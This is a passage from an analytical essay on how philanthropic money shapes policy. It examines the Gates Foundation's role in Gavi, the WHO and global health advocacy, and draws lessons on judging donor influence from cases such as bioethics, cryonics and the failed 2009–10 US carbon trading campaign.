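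The Gates Foundation's global health work has the most measurable results of the four efforts. It also gave a private donor the role most like a government's, with seats on the boards of international funds and regular access to heads of state.

### Founding Gavi and supporting the Global Fund

In the 1990s a newly licensed vaccine could take 10 to 15 years to reach children in developing countries. Many of their governments could not afford the newer vaccines, so manufacturers had little reason to produce more of them. In November 1999 the Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years to a new fund that would buy vaccines for the poorest countries. The foundation described the pledge as the fund's first contribution and said the fund would seek more from governments and companies (Gates Foundation, 1999).

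The fund worked with a new alliance, now known as Gavi, whose partners included the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the World Bank, vaccine makers and the foundation's own vaccine programme. Foundation staff had already spent more than a year discussing the obstacles with the international agencies.

The foundation also helped establish the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. When the Global Fund was in difficulty in January 2012, Gates gave it a promissory note for $750 million, according to *News* (2012), a round-up in the *Journal of Global Health*. The foundation still has a seat on the boards of both organisations.

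Gavi and the Global Fund pay for health services, whereas a think tank can only recommend policy. By choosing which vaccines or treatments to fund, they largely determine which ones are used in countries that can't afford the alternatives. *Who pays for cooperation in global health*, a *Lancet* analysis of these two organisations, the WHO and the World Bank, found that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation had played a disproportionate role in financing three of the four.

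### How pooled purchasing lowered a price

Gavi's best-documented success is the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, hepatitis B and Hib, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia and meningitis. Each child needs three doses. Rich countries use different versions, so manufacturers can sell this one only in poorer countries. Only one company made it in 2001.

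Gavi and UNICEF used pooled purchasing to attract more vaccine manufacturers. Gavi commits the money. UNICEF estimates how many doses each country will need, combines the orders and asks manufacturers for bids, as UNICEF's *Transforming global access to vaccines* explains. The winners get large, predictable orders. Making a vaccine can take up to 24 months, and a company is more willing to expand its factory if it knows who will buy the output. New manufacturers can then compete for the next contract, which pushes the price down.

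Malhame, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping markets to benefit global health*, followed the vaccine over fifteen years:

| Year | Suppliers | Price per dose | Yearly demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 | About $3.60 | Under 50 million doses |
| 2010 | 5 | $2.25 to $3.20 | About 100 million |
| 2015 | 7 approved vaccines | $1.19 to $2.35 | Over 200 million |
| 2019 | 4 selling to UNICEF | $0.69 to $1.20 | About 300 million |

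The vaccine's price fell slowly at first. An evaluation in 2010 found that Gavi had created demand but had not lowered the price or stabilized the supply as much as the alliance had hoped. In 2012 the Gates Foundation took on some of the commercial risk by guaranteeing a new manufacturer a certain volume of sales and paying for technical help. In return, the company charged about 35% less than the next-lowest price available to UNICEF. Malhame and colleagues estimated the saving at about $150 million over four years.

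India then decided to use the vaccine nationwide, which added roughly a third of world demand. In its next tender, UNICEF took bids in two rounds and published prices after the first, so that companies could see their competitors' prices and lower their own. Some second-round bids were as low as 60 cents a dose. Vaccinating 80 million children a year with three doses each cost about $170 million to $290 million at 2019 prices, whereas it would have cost about $860 million at the 2005 price.

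Low prices can also drive suppliers away. During the second round, one manufacturer announced that it would stop making the vaccine and another refused to lower its bid. Both said the business was unsustainable at those prices. UNICEF had tried to prevent this earlier. Its contracts for 2013 to 2016 cost about 15 cents more per child than the cheapest combination of bids, but they made the supply more secure and kept more companies competing.

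Malhame and colleagues worked for Gavi, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation and relied partly on their own experience of running the strategy, so their explanation of why the price fell warrants some caution. The fall itself can be checked against the prices UNICEF publishes.

### How much Gavi raised vaccination rates

In 2000 fewer than 10% of infants in the WHO's African region received vaccines against hepatitis B and Hib. By 2017 more than 70% did, mostly through the pentavalent vaccine. In 2025 the countries that Gavi supports gave 82% of infants a third dose of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, close to the global average of 85%, according to Gavi's *Headline stats*. Gavi also says it reached more than 73 million children that year, a record, and that its work since 2000 will prevent more than 23 million deaths.

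The number of deaths prevented is an estimate that depends on what would have happened without Gavi. Two groups of economists tried to work this out in 2019 and reached rather different conclusions.

*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 countries that were always eligible for Gavi funding with 37 somewhat richer countries that never were. Vaccination rates in the two groups had followed similar trends in the late 1990s. After 2000, coverage against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose by 12 percentage points more in the eligible countries, and deaths of children under five fell by 12 more per 1,000 births. The effect on coverage shrank to about 7 points after adjustment for schooling, urbanisation and political rights but remained statistically significant.

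*Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just below and just above the income limit for Gavi's support, $1,000 per person. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the poorer one qualified for help. Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75% of infants, yet vaccination rates rose by less than 10 percentage points. Most of those doses seem to have replaced vaccines the countries would have obtained anyway.

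Both results could be right because they concern different countries. Dykstra and colleagues say their findings don't rule out larger gains in the poorest countries or from newer vaccines. Their method would also miss any benefit from lower world prices, which would help countries on both sides of the limit.

Neither study measured the effect of the Gates Foundation's money. The foundation gave Gavi $7.7 billion over 25 years, according to Scripps News, but many governments also contributed, led by the United Kingdom and the United States. UNICEF already had long experience buying vaccines for poor countries. The recipient countries contributed $301 million towards Gavi-supported vaccines in 2025, and their health services had to get the doses to children. The foundation can most plausibly claim credit for its early pledge, which let Gavi start work before governments had committed large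 sums.

### Advocacy in European capitals

Gavi needs governments to renew their support every few years, so the foundation works to keep them giving. European governments provide more than half of the world's official aid. The foundation opened an office in London in 2010 and one in Berlin in 2018, and it has representatives in Paris, Brussels and Stockholm.

De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton describe the Gates Foundation's work in the United Kingdom, France and Germany as "network diplomacy". They mean that the foundation builds relationships with governments, as an embassy would, and also with the charities, researchers and journalists who influence those governments. They reconstructed this work from meeting records, lobbying registers and the foundation's public grants database, and used the French foreign ministry's photo library to identify some of Bill and Melinda Gates's meetings.

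Between 2020 and 2023, foundation representatives met British ministers or the most senior civil servants at least 37 times, including eight meetings with the prime minister. In Germany, the foundation reported spending €4.1 million on representing its interests in 2023 and registered 26 staff to deal with politicians. In 2011 it had agreed to match any increase in Germany's contribution to Gavi, so a German minister who gave more could also claim to have brought in private money.

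The foundation made 261 grants for policy and advocacy in the three countries between 2007 and 2024, worth around $400 million. Some recipients depended heavily on it. It provided more than 90% of the budget of Focus 2030, a French group that promotes the UN's development goals. It also supplied more than a quarter of the 2021 budget of DSW, a German foundation working on population and reproductive rights. The head of the Gates Foundation's Berlin office sat on DSW's board of trustees. The foundation gave media companies $35 million to report on health and development, including $12 million to the *Guardian* and $6 million to *Le Monde*. It gave the British think tank ODI $12 million in two grants, partly to find and publicise success stories in development.

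De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues found that these activities complied with US law, which bars private foundations from most lobbying. One exception lets a foundation make specific legislative proposals about programmes it funds jointly with others, such as global health partnerships. A foundation that helps create an institution can therefore discuss laws with governments more freely than one that only pays for research.

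The study documents the foundation's access and spending well, but it can't show how much either changed policy. The researchers had no record of what people said in the meetings. A minister may have met Gates often because the government already wanted to fund vaccines. Jeff Raikes, then the foundation's chief executive, told a British parliamentary committee that it was sometimes "hard to say who influenced whom". Several major donor countries have cut aid sharply since 2023 despite the foundation's efforts.

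The researchers' concern about accountability does not require proof that the foundation changed any particular decision. If a foundation funds the charities, universities and newspapers that might otherwise scrutinise it, governments and voters have fewer independent judgements to rely on. Ploughshares created the same problem on a smaller scale when it funded both advocates of the Iran nuclear deal and a broadcaster that covered the deal.

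### Earmarked money at the WHO

Member states pay the WHO compulsory dues based on their wealth and population. Governments, foundations and others also make voluntary contributions. Dues made up 75% of the WHO's revenue in the early 1970s but now make up about 10%. Donors earmark roughly 90% of the rest, meaning that the WHO may spend it only on purposes they have chosen, so donors decide the use of about four-fifths of the WHO's money.

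In a 2025 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Kennedy and Thakrar of Queen Mary University of London classified every grant to the WHO in the Gates Foundation's public database by disease, health issue and activity. BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio* summarises their results. Between 2000 and 2024 the foundation made 640 grants to the WHO worth $5.5 billion, and from 2010 to 2023 it supplied 9.5% of the organisation's revenue.

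| Purpose | Amount | Share of the foundation's grants to the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases, including polio | $4.5 billion | Over 80% |
| Polio alone | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccine projects, many of them for polio | $2.9 billion | Over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Less than 1% of the Gates Foundation's funding to the WHO went to non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and most cancers, although they cause 74% of deaths worldwide. Even among infectious diseases, the foundation gave about ten times as much for polio as for malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

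Kennedy and Thakrar accept that a donor's narrow interests do no harm if other donors pay for what it leaves out. But when none of the large donors cares much about a problem, the budget is left with what they call a "pocket of poverty". They mainly blame member states, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with the WHO's needs, so the organisation had to take money on whatever terms donors offered.

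A foundation spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments should be the main funders and leaders of the WHO, and that the foundation hoped its share would shrink. In 2022, member states agreed to raise their dues gradually from 16% of the WHO's core budget in 2020–21 to half by 2030–31.

The study shows where the money went, but not what the WHO would have done without it. Without the foundation's $3.2 billion in polio grants, few governments would have funded clinics or clean water in their place, so the foundation probably added to the WHO's work more than it diverted it. But funding also influences what staff and managers focus on, and an organisation with a large polio programme and a tiny budget for health systems will find it hard to treat the two as equal priorities.

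### Technical fixes and health systems

Many critics broaden this complaint, saying the foundation prefers vaccines, drugs and devices to the slower work of improving clinics, housing and sanitation. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reported that more than 97% of the foundation's spending on global health went to infectious diseases, and that about half of the $9 billion it committed between 1998 and 2007 went to recipients in the United States. David McCoy, who analysed the same period for the *Lancet*, said in Undark's *The Gates Foundation’s Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* that the foundation's approach neglects the poverty behind much ill health.

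The foundation's defenders can point to the children who are alive because of vaccines. Jaupart and colleagues concluded that creating a specialised fund, Gavi, had improved children's health. McCoy himself found it hard to argue with the measurable gains. Technical fixes and health systems also overlap more than the criticism implies, because vaccines need refrigerators, transport and trained staff. Gavi's programme has supplied more than 71,000 pieces of refrigeration equipment to over 50 countries. The WHO told CIDRAP that skills and equipment for one disease can help with others.

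Polio is a harder case for the foundation. Health agencies aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000, but it persists in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Eradication would end the cost of fighting polio for good, but the last cases are the most expensive to prevent, and each missed deadline adds to the cost. Marlee Tichenor, a medical anthropologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Undark that the money and labour might do more good elsewhere. A health ministry answerable to voters might well have given up and spent the money on something else. The foundation can keep going for decades, and whether that looks admirable or wasteful will depend on whether the effort succeeds.

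Critics also objected to the foundation's defence of patents during the Covid-19 pandemic. For seven months it rejected calls to waive patent rights on vaccines, then supported a narrow waiver in May 2021, the day after President Biden backed one. Tichenor thinks its opposition delayed the waiver because governments took Gates's views so seriously.

### The malaria memo and the health statistics

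In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, warned the organisation's director-general in a memo that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research was crowding out debate. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members had an interest in protecting each other's work because they shared the same donor, and that this made it hard for the WHO to find independent reviewers. The *New York Times* published details of the memo in February 2008.

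Kochi's main example was a plan to give infants regular doses of a malaria drug whether or not they were ill. He thought the evidence for it had weakened, and said the foundation and scientists it funded had objected strongly when the WHO hesitated. The foundation's head of global health denied that it controlled those scientists and said it encouraged outside review.

The WHO did recommend the treatment in 2010, for places where malaria was common and the drug still worked well. The foundation's scientists may therefore have been right about the medicine. Kochi's complaint about the process would still be valid, because the WHO needs reviewers who can say no without risking their funding. The foundation's conflict-of-interest policy tells employees to stay out of decisions about grants to organisations where they also hold a position. This addresses bias among its own staff but doesn't protect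 outside scientists who fear losing the field's largest funder.

The political scientist Sophie Harman calls this reluctance to criticise the foundation the "Bill Chill". It is difficult to measure because people who keep quiet leave no evidence. Undark's article does show how widely the foundation's money has spread. Every university whose researchers appeared in it had received at least one Gates grant, as had MIT, whose journalism programme publishes the magazine. Several of those researchers still criticised the foundation.

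The foundation also pays for much of the data that health policy depends on. In 2007 it funded the creation of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which estimates how many people each disease kills or disables in each country. Governments and charities use such estimates to decide which problems to fund. In The BMJ, Tichenor asked what it means for public organisations to have even indirect ties to a private foundation that helps decide which health problems count most. She argued that the foundation had expanded private power over global health without creating new ways to hold it to account.

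The foundation doesn't seem to have distorted the figures in its favour. The institute's estimates attribute most deaths to non-communicable diseases, on which the foundation spends little. The foundation's critics also find the data useful, and de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues took the foundation's rank among health donors from the institute's database. But relying on one producer of statistics is risky even if nobody interferes. A mistake in the institute's methods could affect decisions in many countries at once, and few other organisations have the money to produce rival estimates.

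### Hostility to Gates

Americans had already criticized Gates for the school standards his foundation funded, but the accusations became much wilder during the pandemic. In a 2015 talk, he had warned that the world was not ready for an epidemic. In 2020, people circulated the talk as evidence that he had planned Covid-19, and others claimed that he wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips. A YouGov poll for Yahoo News that May found that 28% of American adults, and 44% of Republicans, believed the microchip claim.

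The story was false, but it had some basis in fact. The foundation had funded MIT research on an invisible dye that could store a child's vaccination record under the skin. Gates's wealth, his interest in vaccines and his frequent television appearances also made him easier to blame than a committee of health ministers would have been.

Some hostile groups now use serious research for purposes the researchers did not intend. The World Council for Health, in *The WHO*, cited Kennedy and Thakrar's findings as a reason for countries to leave the WHO. Kennedy and Thakrar had recommended nearly the opposite. They wanted member states to pay more so that the organisation would depend less on Gates. *Trump Administration Releases $600 Million to Gates-backed Gavi After Vaccine Safety Standoff* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine the New American, called Gavi "infamous". Its headline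 described the alliance as "Gates-backed", although Gates had supplied less than a fifth of the latest round of pledges.

This hostility has reached the US government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who named Gates in the subtitle of a 2021 book attacking public health officials, became health secretary in 2025. That June he announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi. He accused it of ignoring vaccine safety but offered no evidence, according to *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters report published by KSL. He objected to vaccines and not only to Gates, so Gavi might have lost the money even with a less famous founder.

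### When governments leave and the donor stays

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO in January 2025, effective 22 January 2026. The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, probably largely because of this. Undark reported in 2025 that the Gates Foundation had become the organisation's largest funder for the first time. This happened mainly because the United States withdrew. The foundation now has more influence over the WHO, which can do less with its smaller budget.

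Gavi faced a similar loss. The United States had been giving it about $300 million a year, or 13% of its funding. At a summit in June 2025, Gavi had secured just over $9 billion towards its $11.9 billion budget for 2026 to 2030, according to Gavi (2025). The foundation pledged $1.6 billion, or $320 million a year, down from more than $1.8 billion over the previous five years. To replace the United States, the foundation would have needed to double its contribution, and to close the whole budget gap, almost triple it.

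The shortfall threatens Gavi's purchasing system as well as the number of children it can reach. Gavi's prices depend on large, predictable orders. Hein (2025), in *Market Shaping Strategy*, told Gavi's board that smaller budgets and orders would strain this arrangement, even as the alliance hoped to save $500 million through lower prices. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) lists malaria vaccines, preventive campaigns and emergency stockpiles among the things the alliance will have to cut back. In 2025, its last fully funded year, 9.5 million infants in the countries it supports still received no vaccines.

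In July 2026 the Trump administration agreed to release $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi. In return, Gavi promised to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative that many studies have found to be safe. The State Department said it expected to regain its seat on Gavi's board and would base future funding on Gavi's performance and reforms.

A government can thus attach conditions to its money just as a private donor can, and its conditions can be worse. Americans can vote out a president whose conditions they dislike, but the families who rely on Gavi's vaccines have no vote in American elections or on the foundation's board. Anyone who wants the foundation to have less influence should hope that governments return with more money and fewer conditions, because the foundation's share of the funding grows when governments leave.

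In May 2025 Gates announced that he would give away virtually all of his wealth through the foundation over the next 20 years, and that it would close in 2045. That is far more warning than MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees, and it leaves time for governments to take over the work. Gavi already requires countries to pay more for their vaccines as they grow richer, and by 2025 countries were paying the full cost of 56 vaccine programmes that had begun with Gavi's money. The countries that still depend on Gavi in 2045 will probably be the poorest and those at war, which are least able to pay for their own vaccines.

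## How much of the result came from the money

Economists could estimate Gavi's effect because only some countries qualified for its support. Few policy movements allow such a comparison. Most accounts of donor-funded movements start from a victory and trace it back to the donors, which probably overstates the money's effect.

### Why famous successes mislead

Political scientists warn against choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome and reached a different conclusion each time.

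A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Imagine 100 movements, half of which have a major funder:

| Hypothetical movements | With a major funder | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 12 | 8 |
| Failed | 38 | 42 |
| Success rate | 24% | 16% |

A historian who studies only the 20 winning movements will find that 12 of them (60%) had a major funder. The historian can describe what those funders did well, and a donor may conclude that money and good strategy usually win. But this history leaves out the 38 funded movements that failed, although many of their funders presumably paid for the same kinds of conferences and fellowships.

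Across all 100 movements, the funded ones succeeded only 8 percentage points more often than the rest. If they would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as the rest, 8 of the 12 funded successes would have happened anyway, and the money produced the other 4. One extra success for every 12 or 13 movements funded might still be worth the money, but it is a much smaller effect than a reader would infer from the 12 histories alone.

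Even those 4 may not have come from the money, because donors choose which causes to support. Suppose a movement can succeed only when public opinion is already moving in its favor, and that 40% of such movements then succeed with or without a rich donor. If donors pick 30 of these movements and overlook 20, the funded movements will succeed 12 times and the others 8 times. That gives the same table even though the money had no effect.

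The bias can also make funding look less effective than it is. A donor who chooses neglected and difficult causes may have a low success rate even if the money helps a great deal.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) came closer than most studies to covering failed movements as well as successful ones. It examined 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Leech, who worked on the study, and Pfaff say it followed the issues for four years and was the only study of its kind to select them at random.

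The finding is a useful corrective, but four years of lobbying is a poor test of law professorships that took twenty years to show results. Rich groups also often face rich opponents, in which case money can matter a lot to each side but explain little about which side wins.

### Donors who joined a rising cause

The American campaign for same-sex marriage had both donors and a strong trend in its favour. Karnofsky (2018), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, discussed research that Open Philanthropy had commissioned on the campaign. He thought philanthropy probably played a part. But more gay people had also come out and more Americans knew someone who had, which probably shifted public opinion substantially. He doubted that the same methods would necessarily work for a cause without such a trend.

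He also noticed that victory changes how people judge earlier decisions. Some moves by outsiders that campaign insiders had considered reckless now look wise, but that may only be because the campaign was going to win eventually anyway.

Schambra makes a similar argument about the American right. In his account, confidence in expert-run government programmes was already collapsing in the 1960s, as the New Left and southern Democrats such as George Wallace attacked them. Almost none of the conservative foundations and think tanks that later became famous existed yet. Conservative donors began building their network soon after the programmes they opposed had run into trouble for other reasons.

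Schambra was partly answering critics who called conservative foundations a conspiracy, so he had a motive to play down their influence. But people who work in philanthropy more often have a motive to exaggerate foundations' influence, and his chronology is hard to dismiss.

### Fields that grew and fields that stayed small

Of Muehlhauser's cases, bioethics is the most encouraging for a donor with limited money. Between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, private funders and others spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on the field, and probably played a major role in remaking medical ethics in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

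None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Early recruits to the Georgetown institute had written one of the field's main textbooks and an influential government report on research ethics, so schools that needed teaching material used the bioethicists' ideas rather than ones doctors had developed.

The funders had picked an unusually good moment. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment had raised questions that courts and officials needed someone to answer. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's judgement since 1903, so it had little to offer. In Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies, medical associations had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch association negotiated euthanasia rules with the legal authorities, and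 bioethicists had no part in any major decision.

This contrast suggests that American bioethicists needed the doctors' neglect as well as the donors' money. It doesn't show how much each contributed, since European bioethicists may also have had less money. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things to build a field and then got lucky with the size of the effect. His best guess is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the funders, though he says it is hard to know.

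Philanthropy also largely sustained cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but neither grew much. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people in roughly half a century. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology hoped to build tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom. The US government funded nanotechnology in the 2000s, but mostly more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. It largely left out Eric Drexler, who had started the field.

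In both fields, advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work. They also spoke dismissively of the established scientists nearest to them, who were most likely to supply recruits and research money. Cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures, resented that an unproven idea got more attention than their own research. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists changed their professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

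That history comes from one side of the quarrel. A simpler explanation for the slow growth is that scientists stayed away because they thought the central claims were wrong. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the early publicity made much difference. A donor can reasonably conclude that seeking publicity before winning over the relevant experts is risky, but two small fields with doubtful science are too little evidence to judge how large the risk is.

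Environmentalism relied mostly on small donors after its early foundation grants, and it grew far larger. The Sierra Club had 16,500 members in 1960 and 246,000 in 1985, while the National Audubon Society went from 32,000 to 400,000. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations employed 40 by 1975.

Environmental laws often cost large companies money, and their benefits are spread across many people or lie far in the future. The environmental movement should therefore have struggled to raise money, yet it won most of its major American laws within about fifteen years. Rich donors with something to gain are evidently not essential. But the movement also benefited from a sudden rise in public concern, which a funder can't count on.

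### The carbon trading campaign

The American campaign for carbon trading in 2009 and 2010 is a rarer case, a well-funded failure that people studied closely. A carbon trading law, also called cap and trade, sets a falling limit on total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit within it. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, and it cut pollution at a lower cost than expected.

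The campaigners had good reasons for confidence. Both presidential candidates in 2008 had supported some version of the policy, and Democrats then won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress. Large companies and environmental groups had formed the US Climate Action Partnership to negotiate a detailed plan. Foundations had committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to climate work worldwide, channelled through a new organisation, ClimateWorks.

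The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Supporters never found the 60 votes they needed in the Senate, and its Democratic leader gave up in July 2010.

Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blamed the climate campaign's design as well as its opponents. She compared it with the campaign for health care reform, which became law in March 2010. The coalition Health Care for America Now had spent two years organising unions and community groups in dozens of states to press members of Congress. Of its $47 million, $27 million came from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. Climate donors spent far more, but mainly on expert negotiation in Washington and on advertising.

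One climate group reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising while the Senate considered the issue. In its advertisements, the group promised jobs and less pollution but explained little about the law. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents had a simpler message, that the law would cost each family up to $3,100 a year in higher energy prices.

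The partnership with business was also lopsided. A company could help negotiate the plan while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it, but the environmental groups had to stand by each concession or the partnership would fall apart. The groups expected business support to bring Republican votes, but Republicans had moved sharply right and were swayed more by fear of conservative activists than by these companies. No Republican senator ended up supporting carbon trading.

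Eric Pooley, a former journalist whose book on the campaign was one of Skocpol's sources, rejected much of this in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* and accused her of hindsight bias. He argued that the partnership was only one part of the plan and had succeeded in its role by getting the bill through the House. Campaigners had also tried to organise in the states, he said, but conditions weren't right, and the chance to pass a bill in Congress would not last long enough to build a movement first. He saw the defeat as a failure of execution, made worse by the recession and by President Obama's decision to put health care first. Pooley was by then working for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the partnership's leading members, so he was defending his employer's strategy.

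Joe Romm, a climate blogger, wrote in Grist that opponents of the bill deserved 60% of the blame for its failure and the media 30%. He thought the biggest avoidable mistake was not using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass some laws with 51 votes. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. She also warned that people who remember a defeat as a near miss will change too little before they try again.

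David Roberts agreed with most of Theda Skocpol's account of what went wrong, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but thought carbon pricing would need changes to the political system, such as an end to the filibuster, as well as a broader coalition. He also noted in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* that if the Washington groups had misread the Republicans, so had most other people.

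The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure one of the competing explanations, corporate lobbying. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, according to Meng's *Learning from past climate policy failures*. Meng and Rode estimated how much each publicly listed company would have gained or lost from the law and matched this with its lobbying. Firms that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. UC Santa Barbara reported that, overall, lobbying by listed companies reduced the bill's chances from 55% to 42%.

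If these estimates are roughly right, the bill had a nearly even chance of passing even after the lobbying. Had it passed, donors would probably be studying the partnership as a model of how to work with business, even though the grants and the mistakes would have been the same. Skocpol's evidence from the Senate suggests that the estimates overstate the bill's chances, at least by 2010.

Skocpol's comparison with health care is weak evidence for a general rule about strategy. It covers only two campaigns, and health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone. The Senate insiders she interviewed also dismissed the health coalition's work as unimportant. Skocpol thinks they were wrong, and pressure from voters probably did help keep nervous House Democrats behind the bill, but there is no way to test whether it would have passed without that pressure.

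### Judging advocates by their skill

Steven Teles, the historian of the conservative legal movement, and Mark Schmitt had drawn a different conclusion from the same two campaigns in a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy". They thought luck might be the main reason Congress passed one bill and not the other. A funder who judged the two sets of advocates by these results could reward the group that had been luckier.

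Teles and Schmitt argue that a funder can seldom tell whether a particular advocacy grant worked. An organisation may do good work for ten years while nobody in power is interested in its subject. Tactics lose their effect as opponents learn to answer them. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support but became nearly useless when every group did it. Groups also benefit from one another's work, and each has a strong incentive to overstate its part in a victory.

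They therefore want funders to spread their money across many efforts, as the conservative donors did, accept many failures, and judge the grants as a whole over as long a period as possible, including the years after a law passes, because some victories don't last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous at the time but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition.

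Their boldest proposal is to evaluate advocates instead of individual campaigns. A good organisation notices when politics is shifting, recruits talented people and changes its tactics when the old ones stop working. Its value may not show up in its own results. Some groups, for example, keep losing young staff to more prominent organisations, which would look like a weakness in an ordinary review but may help the rest of the field.

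Grant officers can learn these things only by staying close to the politics, reading what their grantees write and finding out whom other people in the field trust. Teles and Schmitt compare the work to that of an intelligence analyst who builds a picture from sources she knows to be incomplete or biased. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles likened advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Chance mostly decides when an opening comes, but an advocate who hasn't prepared can't use it.

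Trusting judgement in this way can keep a funder from recognising that a grant is failing. A grant officer who chose an organisation and likes its director can always say that it is still building its strength and hasn't yet had its opportunity. Teles and Schmitt recognise part of this danger when they warn that leaders with close personal ties tend to rate each other too generously. They recommend finding evaluators with good judgement, but a funder also needs someone to point out when those evaluators are wrong, as Horowitz did for the conservative donors.

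Three evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation took the opposite position in a later Stanford Social Innovation Review article. They require each advocacy grantee to state in advance who will achieve what, by when and by how much, and what evidence will show it. Grantees can revise their targets through a formal process and explain the circumstances in their reports, but those explanations do not directly change the finding.

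The evaluators' main example is a 2009 report on teacher quality by the New Teacher Project, which the Walton foundation helped fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech soon after it came out, and the evaluators count this as objective evidence of impact. The foundation's measures for a later report included media coverage and downloads.

Targets set in advance make failure harder to explain away, as MacArthur's did in its nuclear programme. But a download or a mention in a speech shows only that people noticed a report. The law might not change afterwards, or might change for other reasons. Measures this easy to meet can also hide bad news from a funder, much as counting amicus briefs once did for conservative donors. Schmitt told Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification", and that can be just as true of numbers as of a grant officer's opinion.

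As a compromise, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes supplementing expert judgement with a framework that checks projects for nine conditions, such as effective champions and good timing. This could help a funder choose between proposals, but it would be less useful for judging the funder's past choices.

To estimate how much its money contributed, a funder could write down before each grant what it expects and what would persuade it to stop, and later ask someone with no stake in the decision to compare the results. It could also follow the groups it turned down, and compare applicants it narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, as economists did with countries near Gavi's income limit. A single foundation would have too few cases for reliable statistics, and the rejected groups might find money elsewhere. But it would at least see some of the failures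 and unfunded successes that histories of philanthropy tend to leave out.

### The evidence for the four precedents

The evidence for each of the four precedents is better for one programme or episode than for the movement as a whole.

| Case | Main funders | Duration | Clearest result | Strongest rival explanation | Quality of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative legal movement | Olin, Scaife and other conservative foundations; later, large anonymous donors | Since the 1970s | Judges who took Manne's course ruled against regulators more often | Some judges were already moving right, and Republican presidents appointed more conservatives | Fairly good for the course, weak for the movement |
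| Koch-funded institutions | Charles and David Koch, and donors from their seminars | Since the 1970s | Tennessee rejected Medicaid expansion despite business support for it | Many Republican legislators already opposed such policies | Moderate for single fights, weak for the party's move to the right |
| Nuclear arms control | Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares | Since the 1950s | Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act sooner than it otherwise would have | The Soviet collapse and direct warnings from Soviet officials | Detailed testimony, but no comparison group |
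| Gates Foundation and global health | The Gates Foundation, alongside governments | Since the late 1990s | Vaccination rose faster in countries eligible for Gavi | Government money, and vaccines that countries would have bought anyway | Good for Gavi in the poorest countries, weak for the foundation's own share |

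## AI safety advocacy beside the four cases

AI safety advocacy is too young to be studied the way economists studied Gavi. Donors began funding policy work on a large scale only around 2023. Most of the victories and defeats came in 2025 and 2026, when many Americans were turning against AI companies anyway, so some of these outcomes would probably have happened without the donors.

### From research grants to election spending

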